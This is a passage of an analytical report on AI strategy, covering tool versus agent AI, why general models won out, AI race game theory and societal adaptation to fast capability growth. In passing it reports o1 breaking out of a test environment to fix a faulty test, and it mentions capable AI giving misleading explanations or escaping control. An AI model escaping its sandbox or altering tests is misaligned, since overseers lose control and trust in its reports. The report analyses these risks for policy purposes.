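This is a good argument against having a person approve every step, but a much weaker one for generality, since the trading programs, military drones and chess engines in Gwern's essay are all narrow. Drexler can accept most of it, because the limited agents among his services can also work at full speed. He expected specialised services to compete economically, but he did not think this removed the danger from agents. A passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* describes the importance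 of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

Aguirre accepts that market incentives favour autonomy, and wants to change them. Under the liability rules he proposes, a company that removed the manager would save an hour per decision but be liable for more of the damage from any disaster. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

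Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and decide how to use their computing power. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she picks doses at random, she will need on the order of a thousand tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she will need only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Real experiments are noisier, but choosing each test based on earlier results can still be a very large advantage.

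Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed dataset. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain one successful grip, so a program trained on it would have nothing to imitate. A program that can try a movement, see the result and adjust will eventually succeed. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman through similar trial and error, by playing against itself.

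Gwern defines actions broadly, however, and includes a network's choices about which words in a sentence to focus on and how long to compute before answering. These choices improve the answer without giving the system any power over the outside world. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board. A chemist can also run the tests that a program recommends, as Karnofsky proposed, and the only drawback is delay. The learning argument therefore supports using agent-like methods inside a system much more strongly than letting the system act unsupervised, except where it has to learn from the real world faster than people can supervise it.

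A later forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked whose forecast had held up. For several years Karnofsky's looked better than his critics had expected. GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT learned mainly from fixed collections of text and answered questions on nearly everything without pursuing projects of their own. Then companies began turning the same models into agents, largely for the commercial reasons Gwern had given. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training models to be more effective also makes them more agent-like. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test.

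### Why training on everything helps

The case for general systems starts with *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs.

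Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues for general methods, but people often cite it as though it had shown that general systems beat specialised ones. AlphaZero fits his lesson, since it learned without human strategy, yet each trained copy played only one game. Similarly, a developer who follows the lesson would avoid hand-coding the rules of translation, but could still build a program that only translates.

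The further step depends on *transfer*, which means that learning one task improves performance on another. In 2016, Google researchers trained one network to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and found that it could also translate between Japanese and Korean without having seen examples of that pair. The network had evidently learned something about meaning that the languages shared. A separate program for each pair would have had to learn this from scratch, and rare languages may have too few examples for that.

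Language models extend this to almost everything people write. Keeping track of who was in the room helps a model predict the next word of a detective story. The next line of a chemistry paper may depend on arithmetic, and the next reply in an argument may depend on what the speaker believes. A model that learns these skills for one kind of text can reuse them in others.

Transfer has limits. When another Google team trained a single network on 103 languages in 2019, performance improved on languages with little data but tended to worsen on those with plenty, because the languages had to share the network's capacity. Larger networks reduced this decline. Training on many tasks therefore helps most when a task has few examples of its own, and it takes more computing power.

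Generality may also be a by-product of the cheapest way to train. A narrow medical program traditionally needed doctors to label thousands of cases. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains, so developers can collect trillions of words without paying anyone to label them. The resulting system is general because this cheap text covers so many subjects. Even Bloomberg, which wanted a model for finance, trained it in 2023 on about 345 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text alongside about 363 billion tokens of financial text.

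AlphaFold is the best counterexample. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over decades, and training on general text such as novels would not have helped. A specialised system needs little general training if its field has plentiful data of its own and a precise measure of success. The argument for general systems is strongest for jobs that people do in ordinary language, such as legal research or customer service. A developer can still copy one skill from a general model into a small, cheap program and sell only that, but someone has to train the general model first.

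### If one company had held back in 2022

The public record supports Hassabis's claim that other laboratories already had rough equivalents of ChatGPT when OpenAI released it.

| System | Builder | Status before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | Announced in May 2021; limited public tests from August 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | Described in a paper in April 2022; not public |
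| Claude, first version | Anthropic | Trained in spring 2022; not public |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research collaboration | Free to download from July 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Open to the US public from August 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | Released to researchers in August 2022 |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | Described in a paper in September 2022; not public |

BlenderBot 3 was much less useful than ChatGPT, but the main methods behind these systems were already public. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design they all used, in 2017. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in 2020, and in early 2022 it explained how to use human ratings to make such a model follow instructions.

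Anthropic later wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Google had been cautious with LaMDA for longer, but it too released a chatbot after ChatGPT came out. These cases are about as close to an experiment as the question allows, and they suggest that restraint by a single company delayed the public release of such systems by months.

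If OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have released a good general chatbot within a year or two. General systems depended even less on OpenAI's decision, because they already existed. More than a thousand researchers had built one of them, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer. They had no product to sell, so commercial rivalry was not the only reason people built general models.

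The evidence that general AI would have advanced as fast without ChatGPT is weaker. ChatGPT showed investors and executives that the public wanted such systems. Within five months of its release, Microsoft had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google had opened its Bard chatbot to the public and announced the merger of its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis. It is hard to believe that all this would have happened as soon without ChatGPT.

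Some of the later progress was already under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier, in August 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But growth at that rate soon becomes expensive. A training run that costs $100 million would cost $6.4 billion after three years of fourfold growth, if the price of compute stayed the same. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, but companies would still have needed a reason to spend so much, which ChatGPT gave them.

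Most plausibly, general systems would have been built anyway, but the race to build them would have started somewhat later. That delay would have been far shorter than the extra decade or two Hassabis wanted. A delay that long would have required several companies to agree, or someone to act before the method for building them was public. A company accused of creating general AI can therefore fairly say that it was inevitable, though this is a poor defence against the charge of hurrying it.

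### Problems that cross fields

Supporters also believe general systems will do more good than specialised tools. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asks readers to think of AI in biology as a virtual biologist that does all of a biologist's work, including designing experiments and directing the people who run them. He suggests that such systems could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

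The argument for general systems is that nobody knows in advance which field holds the answer to a problem. Someone who wants to prevent Alzheimer's disease may need to connect a protein's shape with a pattern in brain scans, a side effect of a diabetes drug and a flaw in how earlier trials chose their patients. AlphaFold can help only with the protein's shape. Someone also has to decide which specialised programs are relevant, and no human scientist has read more than a tiny part of the literature, so a general system could notice a connection that no specialist was looking for.

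Drexler and Aguirre would reply that a collection of tools can cross fields even if each tool stays in one, as the members of a research team do. Their reply is stronger when somebody already knows what to ask than when the question still has to be found. For that reason, a broad adviser such as Scientist AI is a more serious alternative to Amodei's virtual biologist than a collection of tools is. It could draw on all the same papers and suggest the same experiment without being free to run it.

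The benefit also depends on what limits progress in a field. A general system might propose a hundred times as many treatments for Alzheimer's, but doctors would still have to follow patients for years to see whether the treatments worked. Amodei recognises this limit and expects better predictions and trial designs to reduce the delay, though this is still a forecast. The claim that hard problems need broad knowledge is well founded, but the case for a broad *agent* rests mostly on the value of speed.

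### Unsafe or merely uncompetitive

Very little in the case for general systems implies that narrow AI is unsafe. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings about hidden search and misleading explanations apply to an extremely capable planner that can take on any subject. They count against Karnofsky's tool-AGI, and against Scientist AI if its training fails to work as intended. Gwern raises the safety objection that best fits narrow systems, which is that a program trained only on routine cases can fail badly when something unusual happens, as a driverless car might if its training never included a flooded road. Engineers can address that with wider testing, and it is no reason to prefer an AGI.

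Because of Amdahl's law, transfer and cheap training data, a company that restricts itself to narrow or passive systems may lose to one that does not. Amodei argues that such a restriction may also deprive the public of cures.

A government would be wrong to require specialised AI tools if they were unsafe, even if every country obeyed. But if they are only uncompetitive, the requirement could work, because all rivals would face the same disadvantage. Petrol companies added lead to fuel because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. This put unleaded petrol at a disadvantage until governments restricted lead, but it didn't show that lead was safe.

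The comparison fails on enforcement, because one refinery that kept using lead did limited damage. Commenters cited in Grace's *Superintelligence 16* pointed out that a single dangerous agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A competitive disadvantage can therefore become a safety problem if it tempts even one capable developer to break the rules. A company can make its own products safer by building only tools, but this protects everyone else only if its rivals accept similar limits.

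## The case that it is too late to change course

Many people think it is too late to get rival AI developers to accept the same limits. This view combines several claims, some about software that already exists, some about money, and some that are predictions about what companies and governments would do if anyone held back. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and a claim that defeats a plan to build only specialised tools may be no objection to a plan to go more slowly.

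### Software that nobody can recall

Nobody can uninvent general models. The main methods were public before ChatGPT came out, so any team with enough money could build one again. This is the strongest of the claims, and hardly anyone disputes it.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, strengthen this case. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer or a government later decides. These models are also fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged by about three months on average. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader, 58 points on its Intelligence Index. Xiaomi put its own open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Index points don't convert neatly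 into months, and developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. Even so, if only the leading companies applied a safeguard, people could probably get round it within a year or so by using another developer's model.

But that conclusion depends on the followers continuing to advance. Users can add tools to a released model or train it further, but building a much stronger one takes new research and a lot of compute. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group also estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures are judgments, but if they are roughly right, the leader could slow down for some months, though not for a decade, without losing its place.

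### Money already committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is more than 2% of annual US economic output, though the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. Their suppliers have come to depend on this spending. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia took in $96 billion in one quarter, $89 billion of it from data centres.

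The investment argument is strongest when it concerns people who never chose to bet on AI. Builders, power companies and lenders have planned around AI data centres, and pension funds own shares in the companies behind them. A finance minister with no sympathy for the AI companies could still reasonably fear a sudden halt.

The damage from a halt would depend on what stops. In the scenario Gan uses, a frontier company at full speed puts half its compute into making models more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. One of the AI Futures Project's options for slowing down is to stop the capability research and use all the compute to serve customers. The data centres would then stay busy, though they might not earn enough to satisfy investors who had paid for much better models. Share prices could still fall, but that is a smaller problem than idle data centres and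 unpaid loans.

### Rivals and governments

The remaining claims are about other people's behaviour. Companies fear that if they slow down, competitors will take their customers and staff, and governments fear that rivals will gain a military advantage. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes.

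Parts of the US government have taken a similar view. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a congressional commission on China that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes a speech in which President Donald Trump declared that America "is going to win" the AI race. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. That month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

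These statements are good evidence of what the current US government wants, but weaker evidence of what it would do after an accident or a change of president. Economists and philosophers have modelled the claim about rivals in detail, and their results don't all agree.

### What rivalry does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

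Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Dropping a few precautions makes a team slightly more likely to win, and makes its AI slightly more dangerous if it does. The two effects balance at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each one is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

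Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ set at 1, which means that the most skilled team possible, if it takes every precaution, only ties with the least skilled team taking none.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any skill levels | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
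|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's. A team that knows it has little skill realises it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team drops precautions until the runner-up has nothing to gain by doing the same. At that point, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.3, so the winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

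Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also qualifies the finding about information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less.

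The model shows that competition can make a race more dangerous, but it can't show that the race is unstoppable. Its teams choose once and never react to one another, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers and agreements as ways out of the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of doom. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and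 hope to be the one that wins".

This result helps the "too late" side explain why executives who publicly fear AI keep building it. But the same paper finds that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. It also finds that cutting firms' resources can backfire where there are few competitors, because a firm with more to spend can afford both speed and safety.

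### When firms would slow down by themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing). The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

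A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each one's profit growth rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a firm counts only its own extra progress, the gain is (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single hazard rate and compare it with these two numbers.

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
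|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, and no lasting joint restraint |
| Between the two numbers | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace with safety; permanent racing is no longer stable |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up, it earns 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get from racing throughout. "If we stop, they won't" can therefore be a sound reason to race even when both firms would prefer to stop together.

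Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see only their rivals' deployed models, and so learn about new work after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information makes matters worse. Their teams choose once, so learning about a rival can only affect how many precautions they drop, whereas firms that keep watching each other can punish cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds, in a related model, that when the danger is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor one another well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first.

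Gan's paper on prizes models three labs that start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan borrows the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an input, so the model isn't evidence that labs would race that fast. In the model, if only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead. Open-weight releases don't have this effect because they arrive late and labs keep much of their research private.

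All these models leave out a lot. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, safety research advances at the same rate no matter how much anyone spends on it, and firms know exactly how dangerous racing is.

### A two-lab game

A simpler game, with payoffs invented for this report, shows how much the choice to race depends on beliefs about danger. Two labs each choose to be careful or to race. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab that races also takes *d* off both payoffs, to represent the risk of a catastrophe that neither could escape. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

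| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| Lab A races | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − 2*d*, 2 − 2*d* |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 − *d* by racing. If B races, A gets 1 − *d* by being careful and 2 − 2*d* by racing. In both cases, A does better by racing when *d* is below 1 and by being careful when *d* is above 1.

At *d* = 0.9 the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 0.2 each, though they would get 3 each if both were careful. At *d* = 1.1 both are careful and get 3 each. The labs may also disagree about the danger. Suppose *d* is really 1.5, but A believes it is 0.5. B is careful and A races, so B gets −0.5 and A gets 2.5, less than the 3 A would have got by being careful. The less worried lab sets the risk for both, and good evidence about the danger would have stopped A from racing without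 any treaty.

This reassuring result holds only if each racing lab adds danger of its own. Suppose the risk depends only on whether *anyone* races, so that each lab loses *d* once, whether one lab races or both do. If B is racing, A loses *d* either way and gains 1 by joining in, however large *d* is. If B is careful and *d* is above 1, A prefers to be careful too. Each lab then holds back only if it expects the other to, which game theorists call a trust dilemma.

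Dziuda's explanation of why firms race fits this second version. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that when the risk of catastrophe is higher, firms race at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. It assumes that the winner takes nearly all the gains and that everyone bears the losses from a catastrophe. Even under these assumptions, well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment.

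Fear of catastrophe is most likely to restrain a lab when its own restraint would make the world noticeably safer. That is plausible for a company with a long lead, but much less plausible for one of three companies a few months apart. This weaker incentive among close competitors is the best theoretical support for the claim that it is too late to change course.

### Sunk costs and self-fulfilling claims

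Money already spent is not a reason to continue. If a company has put $60 billion into a project that needs another $40 billion and will then earn $30 billion, it loses $60 billion by stopping and $70 billion by finishing. The same reasoning applies to a national AI programme. This answers the argument that the industry has invested too much to turn back, but not the finance minister's worry about lost wages and unpaid loans, which would be future losses.

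Claims that a race is inevitable can also help to cause it. In the second version of the game, let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B racing. Being careful pays for A only if

*d*(1 − *p*) > 1

With *d* at 2, A should be careful if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to race. An adviser who convinces A that the figure is 60% gives A a sound reason to race. B sees this and races too, so the adviser turns out to be right. But if both labs would have held back without the forecast, it was false when the adviser made it.

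Real companies' expectations can also shift in the other direction. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Public support is weak evidence of what a company will do when a rival releases a better model, but it makes it harder for any of the four to say that the others would never consider slowing down.

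### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the military argument's own assumptions against it. They argue that a state has reason to race for superintelligence only if the first to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. To give that advantage, the system would have to arrive suddenly, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement, and it would have to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

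A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival, and a project this large could hardly stay secret. The rival might attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps by cyberattack or with conventional weapons in the hope of limiting the war. It might hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the United States could not count on winning.

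Finishing first would bring further dangers. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. The military argument requires a sudden leap in ability, and control is likely to be hardest in that case. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably incompatible with democratic checks. They conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma and would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it.

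I think the argument succeeds against anyone whose reason for racing is that superintelligence would be all-powerful. It is less convincing as a prediction of what governments will do. A government that trusted its engineers and doubted that its enemies would attack might still prefer winning to mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could find a superintelligence project because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. But in 2026 the companies most likely to build such a system sell its predecessors to millions of customers, and they use the same kinds of chips for research as for serving those customers.

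*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Either outcome weakens the case for racing, because rivals have reason to fight over a decisive advantage, and coming second is tolerable if there isn't one. Neither argument implies that a state should neglect AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

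### Too late for which choice?

It is too late to choose a world that has only specialised tools. Hassabis's preferred history, in which general systems stayed in the laboratory while narrow ones produced medicines, became impossible once people could download capable general models. A government that now wanted to ban such models would have to search private computers for copies. A narrower choice about new systems is still possible. A hospital can buy a program that only reads scans, and a regulator can require one. Research funders can pay for more projects like AlphaFold, and companies' existing data centres can run those too.

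Slowing down concerns models that don't yet exist, so it matters little that current ones can't be withdrawn. Open-weight models matter more, because they limit how long one company or country could go slowly alone. The serious obstacle is rivalry, and how strong it is depends on how dangerous the rivals think racing is and how well they can check on one another. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the largest training runs would have to look for huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are far easier to find than a file on a laptop.

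## The case for slowing down so society can adapt

Even a limit that inspectors could enforce would only delay AI progress. Many supporters of slower progress want the extra time mainly for people outside the AI companies, such as teachers, judges and the staff who keep hospital computers secure. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had long wished innovation could go faster. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), he writes that his feelings about AI are more complicated, because its benefits and problems are arriving together and people need time to prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks slower development would probably be good for the same reason, but sees no coordinated global effort to achieve it.

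### Capability and readiness

The harm AI does depends on the gap between what it can do and what people are ready for, so the same system can do much more harm in one place than in another. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails, for example, will cost a company more if its staff have never seen such an email. AI capabilities have grown quickly, while preparing for them requires budgets, training courses and legislation, which can take years. Slower progress would give people a chance to catch up.

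Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an electricity company needs 36 months to replace its vulnerable control systems, and that in 18 months criminals will have AI that can break into them. If the company starts today, it will be exposed for 18 months. If slower AI progress means criminals get this AI after 30 months instead, it will be exposed for only six. But if the company waits for the first attack before it starts, it will be exposed for 36 months whether or not AI progress slows. The slowdown would then postpone the damage by a year without reducing it. A delay therefore mainly helps people who are already preparing, or who would start because of it.

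### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the possible preparations by the stage of a harm they address. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Companies and regulators often intervene in the first two stages, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues use *adaptation* for measures that reduce harm at the later stages without changing the AI or its spread. They compare this to climate policy, which involves preparing for a warmer climate as well as cutting emissions.

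Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised emails to a company's staff, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign government. The table lists it with two of their other cases.

| | Stolen documents | Election manipulation | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Criminalise interference; check that social media accounts belong to people | Agree with other countries on how to bring attackers to justice |
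| Defend against it | Train staff to spot false emails; give few people access to secrets | Label where images and videos come from; warn the public | Use AI to detect attacks; share information about them |
| Remedy the damage | Keep some misleading documents on the server | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election | Keep spare equipment and plans for rapid repair |

These measures matter more as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A regulator who wanted to keep a given capability away from criminals would have to watch ever smaller developers. Restrictions also affect legitimate users. If a model refuses to discuss viruses so that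 terrorists can't misuse it, it also becomes less useful to medical students.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and their argument doesn't depend on a general slowdown. But their list helps to show what a slowdown could be good for. Extra time is most useful when a defence takes long to build and somebody has already ordered it. For example, a large replacement transformer for the power grid can take years to arrive. A company hardly needs slower AI progress to hide its staff directory, which it can do within a week.

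### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between the most capable models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. The first model that can do something may need a world-class data centre, but often only a couple of years later, a gaming chip is enough. Defenders can use those years to prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

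Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently ban access to dangerous AI capabilities. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first focus on a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on an AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

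Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising sooner that the capability is coming. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because companies' own tests showed signs of this capability. She suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help infrastructure companies rework their security. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in biosecurity or infrastructure security.

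Her idea implies that some plans to slow down could reduce the warning defenders get. Suppose a dangerous capability will appear in the leading models in 12 months, and in freely downloadable ones six months later. Defenders who wait until it appears in the leading models have six months to prepare, while those who foresee it today have 18. If every developer went at half speed, these periods would double to 12 and 36 months. But if only the leading companies slowed down, their followers could catch up, and the six months of warning might disappear. This would be less of a problem if the followers mostly copied the leaders, because they would then slow down too.

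Toner accepts that the strategy may fail. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She would also be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She is much less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, since nobody has experience of that. Slower progress would help most with threats that arrive close together, because the same officials and engineers would have more time to deal with each one.

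### How far AI moves while a law is written

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides the best-known measure of how fast capability grows. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

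From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled about every seven months. More recent growth has been faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and METR's January figures gave 89 days for the period since 2024. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to enforcement, and AI can do one-hour tasks when drafting begins. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will double six times and reach 64 hours, or eight working days, by the time the law applies. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach just under 11 hours by then and take another 18 months to reach 64.

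The faster figure resembles what has already happened. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, task length grew about 60-fold in 29 months. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so the growth was perhaps nearer 50-fold.

Growth on this scale can make a rule obsolete even if the people who wrote it understood the technology well. For example, a rule that a person must check everything an AI produces is reasonable when each piece of work would have taken a human ten minutes. It is much harder to follow when the AI produces eight days' worth of human work several times a day.

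METR's measure has serious limits, however. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. A system that succeeds only half the time is also too unreliable to run a payroll. Most of a nurse's work lacks the clear goals and easily scored results of METR's tasks.

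Above all, task length does not measure social impact. AI that can do tasks 64 times as long will not put 64 times as many people out of work. A data-entry clerk might lose her job once AI can reliably do a ten-minute task, while a judge might keep his even if AI could do a month of legal research. The calculation shows how quickly the technology a law regulates can change, but not how much people will suffer from that change.

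### How fast institutions have moved

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI as a whole. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The EU has since postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

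| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |

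Employers who use AI to choose staff will face the main rules six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them. The delay supports the claim that institutions need more time than AI developers have been giving them. But it also shows that institutions don't always use the time they have. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready two years after the Act became law.

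Businesses have adopted AI faster than legislators have responded to it, but much more slowly than the models have improved. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of US firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. The share is also a poor measure of how much firms rely on AI.

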